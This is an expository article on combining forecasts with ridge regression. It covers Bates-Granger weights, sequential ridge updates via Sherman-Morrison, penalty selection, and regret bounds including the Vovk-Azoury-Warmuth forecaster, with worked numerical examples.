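# Combining forecasts with ridge regression: weights, prediction bounds and the comparison with simple averaging

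## Combining forecasts: the simple average, regression weights and ridge

Forecast combination merges several forecasts of one quantity into a single forecast, usually as a weighted sum. The forecasts may come from statistical models, physical simulations or people. The simplest method, the simple average, gives every forecast the same weight. Other methods learn the weights from past outcomes. Ridge regression learns them by least squares, with a penalty that keeps the weights small.

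*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea back at least to Francis Galton, who noticed at an ox-judging competition in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses was very close to the animal's true weight. The modern literature starts with *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969), which merged two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and showed that the result could have a lower mean squared error than either set. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reviewed more than 200 publications and called the results virtually unanimous in showing that combining improves accuracy. Practitioners have mostly kept to simple averages. *Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) notes that Consensus Economics, a company that collects and sells combined forecasts, uses them.

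### Why an average can beat its parts

Suppose N models or people each make a forecast, called a base forecast, of the same outcome. At time step t, the N base forecasts form the vector $m_t$ and the outcome is $y_t$. The record runs from step 1 to step T. A combination is a weighted sum of the base forecasts, $w'm_t$, where $w$ is the vector of weights. The simple average sets every weight to 1/N.

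The error of a forecast is the outcome minus the forecast. Squaring it makes overshooting and undershooting count alike and makes large misses expensive: one miss of 10 costs as much as a hundred misses of 1. The usual summary of a record is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which has the same units as the outcome:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-\hat y_t)^2},$$

where $\hat y_t$ is the forecast for step t.

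Suppose two models forecast tomorrow's temperature. Both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero, and their errors are uncorrelated. Each has an error variance of 4, and so an RMSE of 2 degrees. The error of the simple average is half the sum of the two errors, so its variance is (4 + 4)/4 = 2 and its RMSE is about 1.4 degrees. The RMSE is lower because on some days one model runs too warm while the other runs too cold, and those errors partly cancel.

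The gain shrinks quickly when the models err together. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the average is 3.8 and the RMSE is 1.95 degrees, so averaging barely helps. Real forecasters are closer to this case than to the uncorrelated one. In a study of balance-of-payments forecasts listed in Clemen's bibliography, the correlations among three judgmental forecasters ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. Elliott and Liao examined forecasts of US real GDP in the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2019, using every pair of forecasters with at least 40 periods in common. Errors were positively correlated in every pair, and strongly in most, even after Elliott and Liao removed an estimate of the unforeseeable shock. Such correlation is to be expected, because forecasters of the same quantity use much the same data and similar methods.

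### The Bates–Granger weights

Equal weights are a poor choice when one model is much better than another. If the two temperature models have error variances of 1 and 4, and their errors are still uncorrelated, the simple average has an error variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the better model alone. Weights of 0.8 on the better model and 0.2 on the other reduce the variance to 0.8.

Bates and Granger worked out the best weights for a pair of forecasts, and Newbold and Granger extended the result to any number in 1974. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the forecast errors, with each model's error variance on the diagonal and the covariances between models elsewhere. If the base forecasts are unbiased, the combination stays unbiased when its weights sum to one. (Weights that sum to 0.9 would produce forecasts 10 percent too low on average.) The variance of the combined error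 is $w'\Sigma w$, and the weights that minimise it under this constraint are

$$w^{\text{opt}} = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The minimum variance is $1/(\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1})$. It can never exceed the variance of the best single model, because putting all the weight on that model is one of the options the formula ranges over. If all the models are equally accurate and equally correlated, the formula gives back 1/N.

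The formula can give negative weights. With variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.9, the best weights are about 1.57 and −0.57, and the combined variance is 0.54. The worse model's error is mostly a magnified copy of the better model's error, so subtracting some of the worse forecast cancels error that both share. According to Clemen, Bates and Granger thought negative weights anomalous. Many methods forbid them by using convex weights, which are non-negative and sum to one. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part i* (2025), for example, uses convex weights. A convex combination never leaves the range of its base forecasts, which protects against absurd results but can reduce accuracy. In the example above, the best convex weights put everything on the better model and leave the variance at 1.

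The results above assume that $\Sigma$ is known, but in practice it has to be estimated. With ten models, that means estimating ten variances and 45 covariances. When the models' errors are highly correlated, the weights are very sensitive to small mistakes in these estimates. For example, if two models have equal error variances and a correlation of 0.95, the best weights are one half each. But if one variance is overestimated by 10 percent and the correlation is kept at 0.95, the formula gives the other model a weight of 0.97. Newbold and Granger advised forecasters to ignore the correlations altogether, based on their experiments, and Winkler and Makridakis gave the same advice in 1983.

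### The weights as regression coefficients

In 1984 Granger and Ramanathan showed that the Bates–Granger weights are the coefficients of a linear regression of past outcomes on past base forecasts. If the weights sum to one, then $y_t - w'm_t = w'(y_t\mathbf{1} - m_t)$, so the error of the combination is the same weighted sum of the individual errors. Its sum of squares over the record is $T\,w'\hat\Sigma w$, where $\hat\Sigma$ is the average product of past errors, the natural estimate of $\Sigma$. Least squares under the constraint therefore minimises the same expression that Bates and Granger did, with $\hat\Sigma$ in place of $\Sigma$. With ten models, a forecaster can run an ordinary regression with nine free weights instead of writing down the matrix's 55 distinct entries, but the weights are just as sensitive to correlated errors.

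When the weights are estimated by regression, the constraint that they sum to one is optional. Granger and Ramanathan compared the constrained regression with one that drops the constraint and one that also adds a constant term. They recommended the last, in which the constant can absorb a steady bias in the base forecasts. It fits past data at least as well as the other two, which are special cases of it, but it does not necessarily forecast better. The recommendation drew objections almost at once. Clemen's study of GNP forecasts found slightly better results with the constraint, as did a 1986 test by Holden and Peel, in which the simple average also performed well.

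### Ridge regression

Ridge regression changes what least squares minimises. It adds the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a number $\lambda \ge 0$ called the penalty:

$$\min_w \; \sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t - w'm_t)^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i^2 .$$

With $\lambda = 0$, ridge regression is ordinary least squares. As $\lambda$ grows, the weights shrink toward zero. *Ridge Regression* (Hoerl and Kennard, 1970) is the standard treatment of the method and addresses correlated predictors, a problem that also arises in combining forecasts. If M is the matrix with one row of base forecasts per step and y is the vector of outcomes, least squares computes $(M'M)^{-1}M'y$. When the columns of M are nearly alike, the inverse has very large entries. Ridge adds $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry of $M'M$ before inverting, which keeps those entries smaller.

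Two base forecasts with a correlation of 0.95 show the effect when they are scaled so that $M'M$ is their correlation matrix. The data determine the sum of the two weights fairly well, because the forecasts usually rise and fall together and their shared movement shows how strongly the outcome follows them. Only the rare occasions when the forecasts disagree carry information about the difference between the weights, so the estimate of the difference has 39 times the variance of the estimate of the sum. Hoerl and Kennard's formula for the expected squared distance between the least-squares coefficients and the true ones gives 20.5 times the noise variance here, against 2 times for uncorrelated predictors. A ridge penalty of 0.1 reduces the variance part of this distance from 20.5 to 2.7 times the noise variance.

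Ridge biases the weights by an amount that depends on their true values. If the true weights in this example are one half each, the squared bias is about 0.001. If they are 1 and 0, it is about 0.22, and ridge does better than least squares only if the noise variance exceeds roughly 0.0125. Hoerl and Kennard proved that some positive penalty always gives a lower expected squared error in the coefficients than least squares does. The theorem is of limited practical use because the range of penalties it covers depends on the true coefficients and the noise variance, which the forecaster does not know. The proof also assumes a fixed linear model whose errors are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Hoerl and Kennard conceded that no clear-cut automatic rule for choosing the penalty would follow, and suggested computing the coefficients over a range of penalties and looking at how they stabilize.

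They also described ridge as choosing, among all weight vectors that fit the past equally well, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. When the base forecasts are nearly interchangeable, many weight vectors fit almost equally well, and ridge avoids combinations such as +12 on one model and −11 on a nearly identical one unless they fit the past much better. Ridge weights can still be negative and need not sum to one, as the survey of combination rules in *Expert Aggregation for Financial Forecasting* (2021) notes, so the combined forecast can fall outside the range of the base forecasts.

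Ridge can forecast worse than ordinary least squares even when the base forecasts are correlated, which is the standard reason for using a penalty. In an early application, *Composite Earnings Forecasting Efficiency* (Guerard and Beidleman, 1987) combined analysts' forecasts of earnings per share with time-series forecasts for 35 chemical, food and utility firms. The two kinds of forecast were highly correlated, but ordinary least squares forecast better than ridge.

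### Forecasting one step at a time

A regression fitted to a whole record has an unfair advantage over the simple average on that record. Equal weights are one of the candidates that least squares considers, so in hindsight the fitted weights cannot lose. A fair comparison has to respect the order in which information arrives. Sequential combination, also called online combination, does so by repeating four steps for t = 1, 2, and so on up to T:

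1. The N base forecasts $m_t$ arrive.
2. The forecaster chooses weights $w_t$ and issues the combined forecast $w_t'm_t$.
3. The outcome $y_t$ becomes known, and the forecaster records the squared error.
4. The forecaster updates the weights for step t + 1.

The rule for step 2 may use the outcomes up to $y_{t-1}$ and all base forecasts up to and including $m_t$. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012) formally defines the rule in the same way, but allows some base forecasters to give no forecast at some steps. Here, all N give a forecast at every step.

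Deswarte, Gervais and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential model aggregation for production forecasting*, applied this protocol to the production of a synthetic reservoir. The usual practice is to calibrate a reservoir model until it reproduces past production, which means solving a hard inverse problem. They instead ran a set of uncalibrated models that together represented the initial uncertainty about the reservoir, and combined the simulated forecasts to predict the next time step. For the weights they tried ridge regression, the lasso (a relative of ridge that penalizes the absolute size of the weights) and the exponentially weighted average, a convex rule that gradually moves weight toward the models with smaller past losses. Neither the protocol nor the ridge formula requires any assumption about how the outcomes are generated, so theorists can judge a sequential rule on any sequence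 of data by its regret, which is its total squared error minus that of the best fixed weights in hindsight.

### The forecast combination puzzle

In practice, the simple average often forecasts better than estimated weights, even though estimated weights should be superior with enough data. Stock and Watson (2004) named this the forecast combination puzzle in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*. Using data from 1959 to 1999, they found that the most successful combinations, including the mean, were the least sensitive to the recent performance of the individual forecasts.

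In 1989 Clemen asked why the simple average works so well and when other methods work better. For ridge regression, the answer to the second question depends on how the method sets its weights as each new outcome comes in, and on what bounds can be proved for its errors and forecasts.

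## How ridge regression computes the weights at each step

At step t the forecaster knows the outcomes of steps 1 to t − 1, and ridge minimises the penalised sum of squared errors over those steps. The sum is quadratic in the weights, so its minimum lies where its derivative is zero:

$$\Big(\lambda I+\sum_{s=1}^{t-1} m_s m_s'\Big)\,w=\sum_{s=1}^{t-1} y_s m_s ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Call the matrix on the left $A_{t-1}$ and the vector on the right $b_{t-1}$. The weights and the combined forecast for step t are then

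$$w_t=A_{t-1}^{-1}b_{t-1},\qquad \hat y_t=m_t'A_{t-1}^{-1}b_{t-1}.$$

Each entry of A is the sum of the products of two models' past forecasts, with λ added on the diagonal. Each entry of b is the sum of the products of one model's forecasts with the outcomes. The forecaster needs to store only A and b, not the past forecasts and outcomes. When $y_t$ arrives, the forecaster adds $m_tm_t'$ to A and $y_tm_t$ to b.

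A positive penalty makes A invertible from the start, even with 50 models and three past outcomes. Before any outcome is known, b is zero, so every weight is zero and the first forecast is 0 whatever the base forecasts are. *Ozone ensemble forecast with machine learning algorithms* (Mallet, Stoltz and Mauricette, 2009) starts this way, while Deswarte and colleagues use equal weights at the first step. *Agrégation séquentielle de prédicteurs* (Stoltz, 2010), a French survey of sequential combination, leaves the first 30 of 126 days out of its ozone scores, partly because the first forecast is so bad.

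### Two models and two outcomes

Take λ = 1 and two models. At step 1 they forecast $m_1=(2,1)$ and the outcome is 2. At step 2 they forecast $m_2=(1,2)$ and the outcome is 1. The totals are

$$A_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}6&4\\4&6\end{pmatrix},\qquad b_2=2\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}+1\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5\\4\end{pmatrix}.$$

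The inverse of $A_2$ has 0.3 on the diagonal and −0.2 elsewhere, so the weights are (0.3 × 5 − 0.2 × 4, −0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 4) = (0.7, 0.2). For $m_3=(2,1)$, the ridge forecast is 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.6, and the simple average is 1.5.

Model 1 was exactly right both times, so least squares without a penalty would give it all the weight. Those weights, (1, 0), have no past error but a penalty of 1. The ridge weights have a past squared error of 0.17 and a penalty of 0.53, for a lower total of 0.70.

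As with the two correlated forecasts earlier, the data determine the sum of the two weights much more precisely than their difference. In this example, ridge multiplies the least-squares sum by 9/(9 + λ) and the least-squares difference by 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the sum falls from 1 to 0.9 and the difference from 1 to 0.5, which gives weights of 0.7 and 0.2. With any number of models, ridge most strongly shrinks the combinations of weights about which the past forecasts provide the least information.

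### Updating the weights after an outcome

Inverting an N × N matrix from scratch takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of N. Koehler (2026), in *The Online Ridge Forecaster*, a set of lecture slides, gives the standard way round this. The new matrix $A_t$ differs from $A_{t-1}$ only by the product $m_tm_t'$, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse after a change of that kind:

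$$A_t^{-1}=A_{t-1}^{-1}-\frac{A_{t-1}^{-1}m_t\,m_t'A_{t-1}^{-1}}{1+h_t},\qquad h_t=m_t'A_{t-1}^{-1}m_t .$$

The computation per step now grows with the square of N. For the 104 reservoir models of Deswarte and colleagues, this reduces the computation per step by a factor of roughly 100. Koehler calls the method recursive least squares and credits it, with a question mark, to Gauss.

The number $h_t$ is the leverage of the current base forecasts. It is large when $m_t$ points in a direction that past forecasts have rarely taken.

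The weights have an update of their own. Because $A_{t-1}w_t=b_{t-1}$, adding the new outcome gives $A_tw_{t+1}=A_{t-1}w_t+y_tm_t=A_tw_t+m_t(y_t-m_t'w_t)$. Multiplying by $A_t^{-1}$ leaves

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+A_t^{-1}m_t\,(y_t-\hat y_t)=w_t+\frac{A_{t-1}^{-1}m_t}{1+h_t}\,(y_t-\hat y_t).$$

The new weights are the old weights plus a correction proportional to the last error. Mallet and colleagues use the first of these two forms, but because many monitoring stations measure ozone each day, they add up the corrections from all the stations.

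Suppose the third outcome in the example is 2. The error is 0.4, the vector $A_2^{-1}m_3$ is (0.4, −0.1) and the leverage is 0.7. The correction is (0.4, −0.1) × 0.4/1.7, or about (0.094, −0.024), and the weights move to about (0.794, 0.176). Model 2's weight falls, even though the combined forecast was too low and model 2's forecast was positive, because at step 2 model 2 forecast twice as much as model 1 and the outcome was only 1. Raising the first weight alone would increase the error at step 2, and lowering the second weight offsets about half of that increase.

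With the new weights, the forecast for (2, 1) would be 1.76 instead of 1.6, so the update closes 41 percent of the gap to the outcome. In general, an update closes a share $h_t/(1+h_t)$ of the gap. If the same base forecasts came up again, the next update would close 29 percent of the new gap, and after a hundred repeats an update would close less than 1 percent. Ridge therefore learns more and more slowly. This is right if one fixed set of weights is best throughout, but a problem if the models' quality changes.

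Koehler also derives the same weights from Bayes' rule. Koehler assumes that the true weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero with variance a, and that each outcome is the weighted sum of the base forecasts plus normal noise with variance σ². The average of the weights, given the data so far, is then the ridge solution with λ = σ²/a. The penalty λ is therefore larger when the outcomes are noisier or when a is smaller, which means a stronger belief that the weights are near zero.

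### Forecasts outside the range, and forecasts near zero

Ridge weights need not sum to one, so with weights of 0.7 and 0.2, two base forecasts of 1 combine to 0.9, which is below both. Negative weights can move the combined forecast further outside the range of the base forecasts. For example, if the weights are 1.57 and −0.57 and the models forecast 20 and 24, the combined forecast is 17.7.

Because ridge weights need not sum to 1, they can correct a bias that all the models share. If every model forecasts 10 percent too high, weights that sum to about 0.91 remove the error, which a convex combination cannot do. Stoltz applied a variant of ridge regression to single ozone models, one at a time, so that it learned only a scaling factor for each. The RMSE of the worst of the 48 models fell from 35.8 to 24.8 micrograms per cubic metre.

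Ridge regression can produce absurd forecasts. Stoltz found strongly negative ridge weights on the ozone models, although the weights often summed to nearly 1, and warned that away from the monitoring stations such weights might produce disastrous or even negative concentrations. A partial remedy is to clip the forecast to a range known to contain the outcome. Clipping never increases the squared error, but it doesn't correct absurd forecasts that fall within the range.

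A large penalty causes a different problem. This is what happens to the forecast for $m_3=(2,1)$ in the example as λ grows:

| Penalty λ | Weight on model 1 | Weight on model 2 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.949 | 0.040 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 0.282 | 0.191 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.13 |

If a forecaster distrusts the estimated weights and sets a large penalty, ridge regression shrinks the weights, and therefore the combined forecast, toward zero. Zero is a sensible forecast for a stock return but a very poor one for a country's electricity demand. Shrinking the weights toward 1/N instead, where N is the number of forecasts, avoids this problem because the combined forecast then approaches the simple average.

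The units also matter, because λ is added to sums of squared forecasts. If the forecaster records the same quantities in units ten times smaller, every forecast and outcome is ten times larger and the sums in A grow a hundredfold. A penalty of 1 then has the same effect as a penalty of 0.01 had before. The third forecast in the example becomes 19.9 in the new units, whereas converting the original forecast would give 16. Deswarte and colleagues forecast pressures and flow rates of very different sizes, and searched for the ridge penalty between $10^{-30}$ and $10^{30}$.

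The choice of zero point has an equally large effect. If we add 10 to every forecast and outcome in the example, as a change of temperature scale might, and keep λ = 1, the weights become (0.749, 0.249). The forecast becomes 11.73, which is 1.73 on the old scale instead of 1.60. The difference between the weights is still 0.5, but their sum is now 0.998. When the values are around 11 or 12, a sum even slightly below 1 causes large errors, so the penalty barely affects the sum. Far from zero, ridge therefore behaves almost as if the weights had to sum to one, while their difference shrinks as before. Subtracting the average of past outcomes from all forecasts and outcomes makes the result independent of the zero point, and a large penalty then pulls the forecast toward that average.

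### Exponentially weighted averaging

The main alternative in this literature keeps the weights convex. The exponentially weighted average gives model j the weight

$$w_{j,t}=\frac{\exp\big(-\eta\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}(y_s-m_{j,s})^2\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp\big(-\eta\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}(y_s-m_{k,s})^2\big)},$$

where η > 0 is the learning rate. After two steps of the example, model 1 has a total squared error of 0 and model 2 has a total of 2. With η = 1 the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the forecast for (2, 1) is 1.88. As η falls toward zero the weights approach 1/N, so the cautious end of the range is the simple average, where ridge's is zero. As η grows, all the weight goes to the model with the smallest past error.

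Deswarte and colleagues judged the method safer than ridge because its weights are convex. They also found that no convex weights could match the water rate at one well, because it ended up outside the range of all 104 simulations. The forecasts therefore have to cover a wide enough range before they are combined. In *Ensemble model aggregation using a computationally lightweight machine-learning model*, O'Donncha, Zhang and colleagues (2018) made 119 forecasts of ocean waves by perturbing the inputs of one fast model. They designed the perturbations partly by hand so that the range of forecasts covered what the buoys measured.

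A less visible weakness is that the formula looks at each model's errors separately and ignores how they offset each other. Suppose the outcome is always 10 and two models always forecast 11 and 8. Their squared errors are 1 and 4 per step, so the weight moves to the first model and the combined forecast settles at 11. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 would give exactly 10.

The exponentiated gradient method fixes this by replacing the squared error in the exponent with $2(\hat y_s-y_s)\,m_{j,s}$, the slope of the combination's squared error with respect to model j's weight. When the combination is too high, the models with the highest forecasts lose weight, regardless of how accurate they have been individually. In the example, the weights then move toward 2/3 and 1/3. Mallet et al. and O'Donncha et al. both use this method.

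### Choosing the penalty from past losses

Setting λ = 0 always gives the best fit to past data, so a forecaster cannot choose λ by comparing how well the fitted weights match the past. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* gives a practical method, which it credits to Vivien Mallet. The forecaster fixes a grid of penalties and runs a separate ridge combination for each. At every step, each combination makes a forecast using only earlier outcomes, and its squared error is added to its running total. At step t, the forecaster uses the penalty with the lowest total squared error so far.

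In the two-model example with a grid of 0.1, 1 and 10 for λ, all three values give a forecast of zero at step 1. At step 2 they give 1.57, 1.33 and 0.53. The outcome is 1, so λ = 1 has the smallest error and the forecaster uses it at step 3. At that step λ = 0.1 gives the best forecast, 1.94 against an outcome of 2, but λ = 1 still has the lowest total error, so the forecaster uses it again at step 4.

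Deswarte and colleagues found that the grid's spacing hardly mattered as long as the grid covered the right orders of magnitude. The electricity study starts with a single value and extends the grid whenever the chosen value is at an edge, adding three values beyond that edge, each double the previous one at the upper edge or half the previous one at the lower edge.

Ridge regression can predict almost as well without knowing the best penalty in advance. On Stoltz's ozone data, ridge with the grid had an RMSE of 20.81, against 20.77 for the best constant penalty in hindsight. This was an easy case, though, since λ = 0 gave 20.79. With up to 241 stations reporting each day and only 48 weights to learn, the data soon had more influence on the weights than any moderate penalty.

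The method has no guarantee that its loss will stay close to that of the best penalty on the grid. Its early choices are based on only a few errors. Later, it is slow to switch, because a penalty that has built up a lead over a long record keeps being chosen for some time after another has become better. One very large early error can also keep a good penalty from being chosen for much of the record. Theoretical formulas for tuning parameters exist, but they tend to do worse in practice. Stoltz attributes this to their protecting against every possible sequence of outcomes, which makes them react too slowly to the actual one. Even with a grid of 100 candidate penalties, ridge had disastrous errors on a few of the 70 series in the reservoir study. The penalties are also scored on one-step forecasts, and Deswarte and colleagues found no satisfactory automatic choice for forecasts further ahead.

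### Forgetting old data when the models change

A model can improve after a revision or get worse when conditions change, but ordinary ridge gives an error from three years ago the same influence as yesterday's. The simplest remedy is to compute A and b from a window of the last H steps. Each step then requires two Sherman–Morrison updates, one to add the newest forecasts and one to remove the oldest.

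A short window brings back the estimation problem that the penalty was meant to control. With 48 models and a window of 50 single outcomes, there is about one observation per weight. The weights can also jump on an uneventful day because an extreme observation has just dropped out of the window. Mallet and colleagues note that no useful guarantee on regret can hold for a windowed rule. The forecaster also has to choose the window length, and can search for it on a grid together with the penalty. In the temperature study that used convex weights, the best average scores came without a window.

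Discounting keeps the old data but counts recent data more. Mallet and colleagues choose the weights that minimise

$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^N w_i^2+\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\Big(1+\frac{100}{(t-s)^2}\Big)(y_s-w'm_s)^2 .$$

Yesterday's error counts 101 times, an error from ten days ago counts twice, and errors from the distant past keep a weight of almost exactly 1. On day 126 of a record, yesterday makes up 35 percent of the total weight. That is reasonable when a day brings a couple of hundred measurements, but with one outcome per day the forecast weights would depend too heavily on a single noisy number. After several thousand steps the rule is close to plain ridge again, because the extra weight on recent steps never adds up to more than about 164 ordinary steps. The Sherman–Morrison shortcut also stops working, since the weight on every past step changes each day and the forecaster has to recompute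 the sum A.

On the ozone data, Stoltz reports an RMSE of 20.77 for plain ridge, 20.03 with a window and 19.45 with discounting, all with the parameters that turned out best in hindsight. Each variant has one more parameter than plain ridge, so some of its advantage may come from choosing that parameter in hindsight, and a forecaster working in real time should expect a smaller gain.

*Minimax filtering for sequential aggregation* replaces forgetting with a model in which the weights change from step to step according to a linear equation with uncertain parameters. It tracks the weights with a minimax filter, which guards against the worst errors within stated bounds. For comparison, it also uses a Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a quantity that changes over time and is observed with noise. In Koehler's Bayesian derivation, ridge is the special case of a Kalman filter in which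 the weights never change. Allowing them to drift adds uncertainty at every step, which stops the corrections from shrinking toward zero. The forecaster has to choose the drift rate carefully, because the weights adapt slowly if it is too low, as in plain ridge, and follow noise if it is too high.

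## What ridge guarantees for any sequence of data

Hoerl and Kennard's theorem assumes a fixed linear model, and Koehler's derivation of the penalty assumes normal noise. A forecaster can rarely check either assumption. Some results about sequential ridge need neither assumption and hold for every sequence of base forecasts and outcomes, even one an opponent designed to make ridge fail.

Such results cannot promise small errors. If a coin toss decides whether each outcome is +1 or −1, the best forecast is 0 and the squared error is 1 at every step. The best fixed weights usually do hardly better on that record, though, so it is still possible to bound the difference. For a fixed weight vector u, the regret relative to u is

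$$R_T(u)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-\hat y_t)^2-\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-u'm_t)^2,$$

and the regret of the method is the largest value of $R_T(u)$ over all u. The choice of comparison matters. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part i* measures regret against the best single model and against the best convex combination. Ridge competes with every weight vector, which includes both of these and the simple average.

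Vovk (2001), in *Competitive On-line Statistics*, stresses that bounds of this kind always hold, whereas most statistical bounds hold only with high probability or on average. They always hold because they follow from algebra, without any assumption about where the data came from.

### The ridge identity

For sequential ridge the algebra gives an exact equation. Zhdanov and Kalnishkan (2011), in *An Identity for Kernel Ridge Regression*, state it in a more general form. For combining forecasts it reads

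$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{(y_t-\hat y_t)^2}{1+h_t}=\min_u\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-u'm_t)^2+\lambda|u|^2\Big),$$

where $\hat y_t$ is the ridge forecast, $h_t$ is the leverage and $|u|^2$ is the sum of squared weights. The left side contains the errors that ridge made in real time, each reduced according to how unusual the base forecasts were. The right side is the penalised loss of the best weights in hindsight.

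The identity holds in the earlier two-model example. Ridge's first two forecasts were 0 and 1.33, the outcomes were 2 and 1, and the leverages were 5 and 2.33. The left side is therefore 4/6 + 0.111/3.33 = 0.70, which equals the penalised loss of the weights (0.7, 0.2).

The proof takes one step at a time. Call the right side $M_t$ when the record stops at step t. Before $y_t$ arrives, the penalised loss is a quadratic bowl with its lowest point $M_{t-1}$ at the ridge weights $w_t$. The new outcome adds the term $(y_t-u'm_t)^2$. Moving the weights away from $w_t$ reduces this term but increases the old loss, and the cheapest move that raises the forecast by δ increases the old loss by $\delta^2/h_t$. The new minimum is therefore

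$$M_t=M_{t-1}+\min_\delta\Big(\frac{\delta^2}{h_t}+(y_t-\hat y_t-\delta)^2\Big)=M_{t-1}+\frac{(y_t-\hat y_t)^2}{1+h_t}.$$

The best δ is $h_t/(1+h_t)$ times the error, and ridge's update closes the same fraction of the gap. Since $M_0=0$, summing the steps gives the identity.

Zhdanov and Kalnishkan prove the identity differently. They treat the outcomes as if they followed a normal model like Koehler's and compute the probability density of the whole record in several ways. One is to multiply the density of each outcome given the earlier ones. This puts the left side of the identity in the exponent, because the model's forecast for step t has mean $\hat y_t$ and a variance proportional to $1+h_t$. Another is to average over all possible weights, which puts the right side there. Both calculations give the same density for any numbers, so the identity holds even if the normal model is false.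 Zhdanov and Kalnishkan call it remarkable that a probabilistic proof gives a worst-case result.

Zhdanov and Vovk (2009) conclude in *Competing with Gaussian linear experts* that, if the base forecasts stay bounded, the leverage tends to zero and the denominators tend to 1 as the record grows. The ratio of ridge's total squared error to the best penalised loss then tends to 1, unless some fixed weights have a finite total error over an endless record, in which case ridge's total is also finite. The result does not specify how long the record must be for the ratio to be close to 1.

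### A bound for clipped ridge

To get a bound for a finite record, split each squared error into the part that the identity covers and the rest:

$$(y_t-\hat y_t)^2=\frac{(y_t-\hat y_t)^2}{1+h_t}+(y_t-\hat y_t)^2\,\frac{h_t}{1+h_t}.$$

Ridge's loss exceeds the penalised minimum by the sum of the last terms, which is large only if ridge makes big errors when the leverage is high.

Suppose the forecaster knows a number B such that every outcome lies between −B and B, and clips the ridge forecasts to that range. Clipping cannot increase any error, and no squared error can now exceed $4B^2$. The fraction $h_t/(1+h_t)$ is at most $\ln(1+h_t)$. These logarithms add up neatly, because adding $m_tm_t'$ to the matrix A multiplies its determinant by $1+h_t$. Zhdanov and Vovk obtain

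$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-\hat y_t^{\,\text{clip}})^2\le\min_u\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-u'm_t)^2+\lambda|u|^2\Big)+4B^2\sum_{k=1}^{N}\ln\Big(1+\frac{\mu_k}{\lambda}\Big),$$

where $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_N$ are the eigenvalues of $\sum_t m_tm_t'$. Each eigenvalue measures how much the base forecasts have varied, or lain away from zero, in one of N perpendicular directions. If every base forecast lies between −X and X, the sum of logarithms is at most $N\ln(1+TX^2/\lambda)$. The cost of learning therefore grows in proportion to the number of models but only logarithmically with the length of the record.

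### The Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster

A small change to ridge removes the factor 4 and the need to know B. Vovk, and independently Azoury and Warmuth, proposed adding the current base forecasts to A before forecasting, when the outcome is still unknown. The Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth (VAW) forecast is

$$m_t'A_t^{-1}b_{t-1}=\frac{\hat y_t}{1+h_t},$$

the ridge forecast divided by one plus the leverage. It is what ridge would forecast after seeing one extra, invented observation with the current base forecasts and an outcome of 0. When the base forecasts look unfamiliar, VAW therefore moves toward zero.

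Comparing its squared error with the step-t term of the identity gives

$$\Big(y_t-\frac{\hat y_t}{1+h_t}\Big)^2-\frac{(y_t-\hat y_t)^2}{1+h_t}=\frac{h_t}{1+h_t}\,y_t^2-\frac{h_t}{(1+h_t)^2}\,\hat y_t^{\,2}.$$

Dropping the negative term and summing as before yields the standard bound, which Gaillard, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2018), in *Uniform regret bounds over R^d for the sequential linear regression problem*, state as

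$$R_T(u)\le\lambda|u|^2+B^2\sum_{k=1}^{N}\ln\Big(1+\frac{\mu_k}{\lambda}\Big)\quad\text{for every }u.$$

B now appears only in the analysis. The forecaster never uses it.

*Random feature-based double Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth algorithm for online multi-kernel learning* (2025) uses VAW to train each of N predictors and again to combine their forecasts. The second use adds a term of the same form, N times a logarithm, to the regret bound.

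### Is VAW really four times better?

*Competitive On-Line Linear Regression* (Vovk, 1997) showed that VAW attains the best possible constant in this bound and that ridge's constant can be four times worse. It is still unclear how much worse ridge has to be. According to Zhdanov and Vovk, the 4 in the clipped-ridge bound cannot fall below about 2.16, because in an example by Vovk clipped ridge has nearly the maximum squared error, $4B^2$, at almost every step. That example requires unbounded base forecasts. When the base forecasts are bounded, the known lower bound on the constant is 1, and it holds for every method.

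A worse guarantee need not mean worse forecasts. In the two-model example, ridge's three forecasts are 0, 1.33 and 1.60, and VAW's are 0, 0.40 and 0.94. The outcomes are 2, 1 and 2, so ridge's total squared error is 4.27 and VAW's is 5.48. (The simple average forecasts 1.5 each time and has a total of 0.75.)

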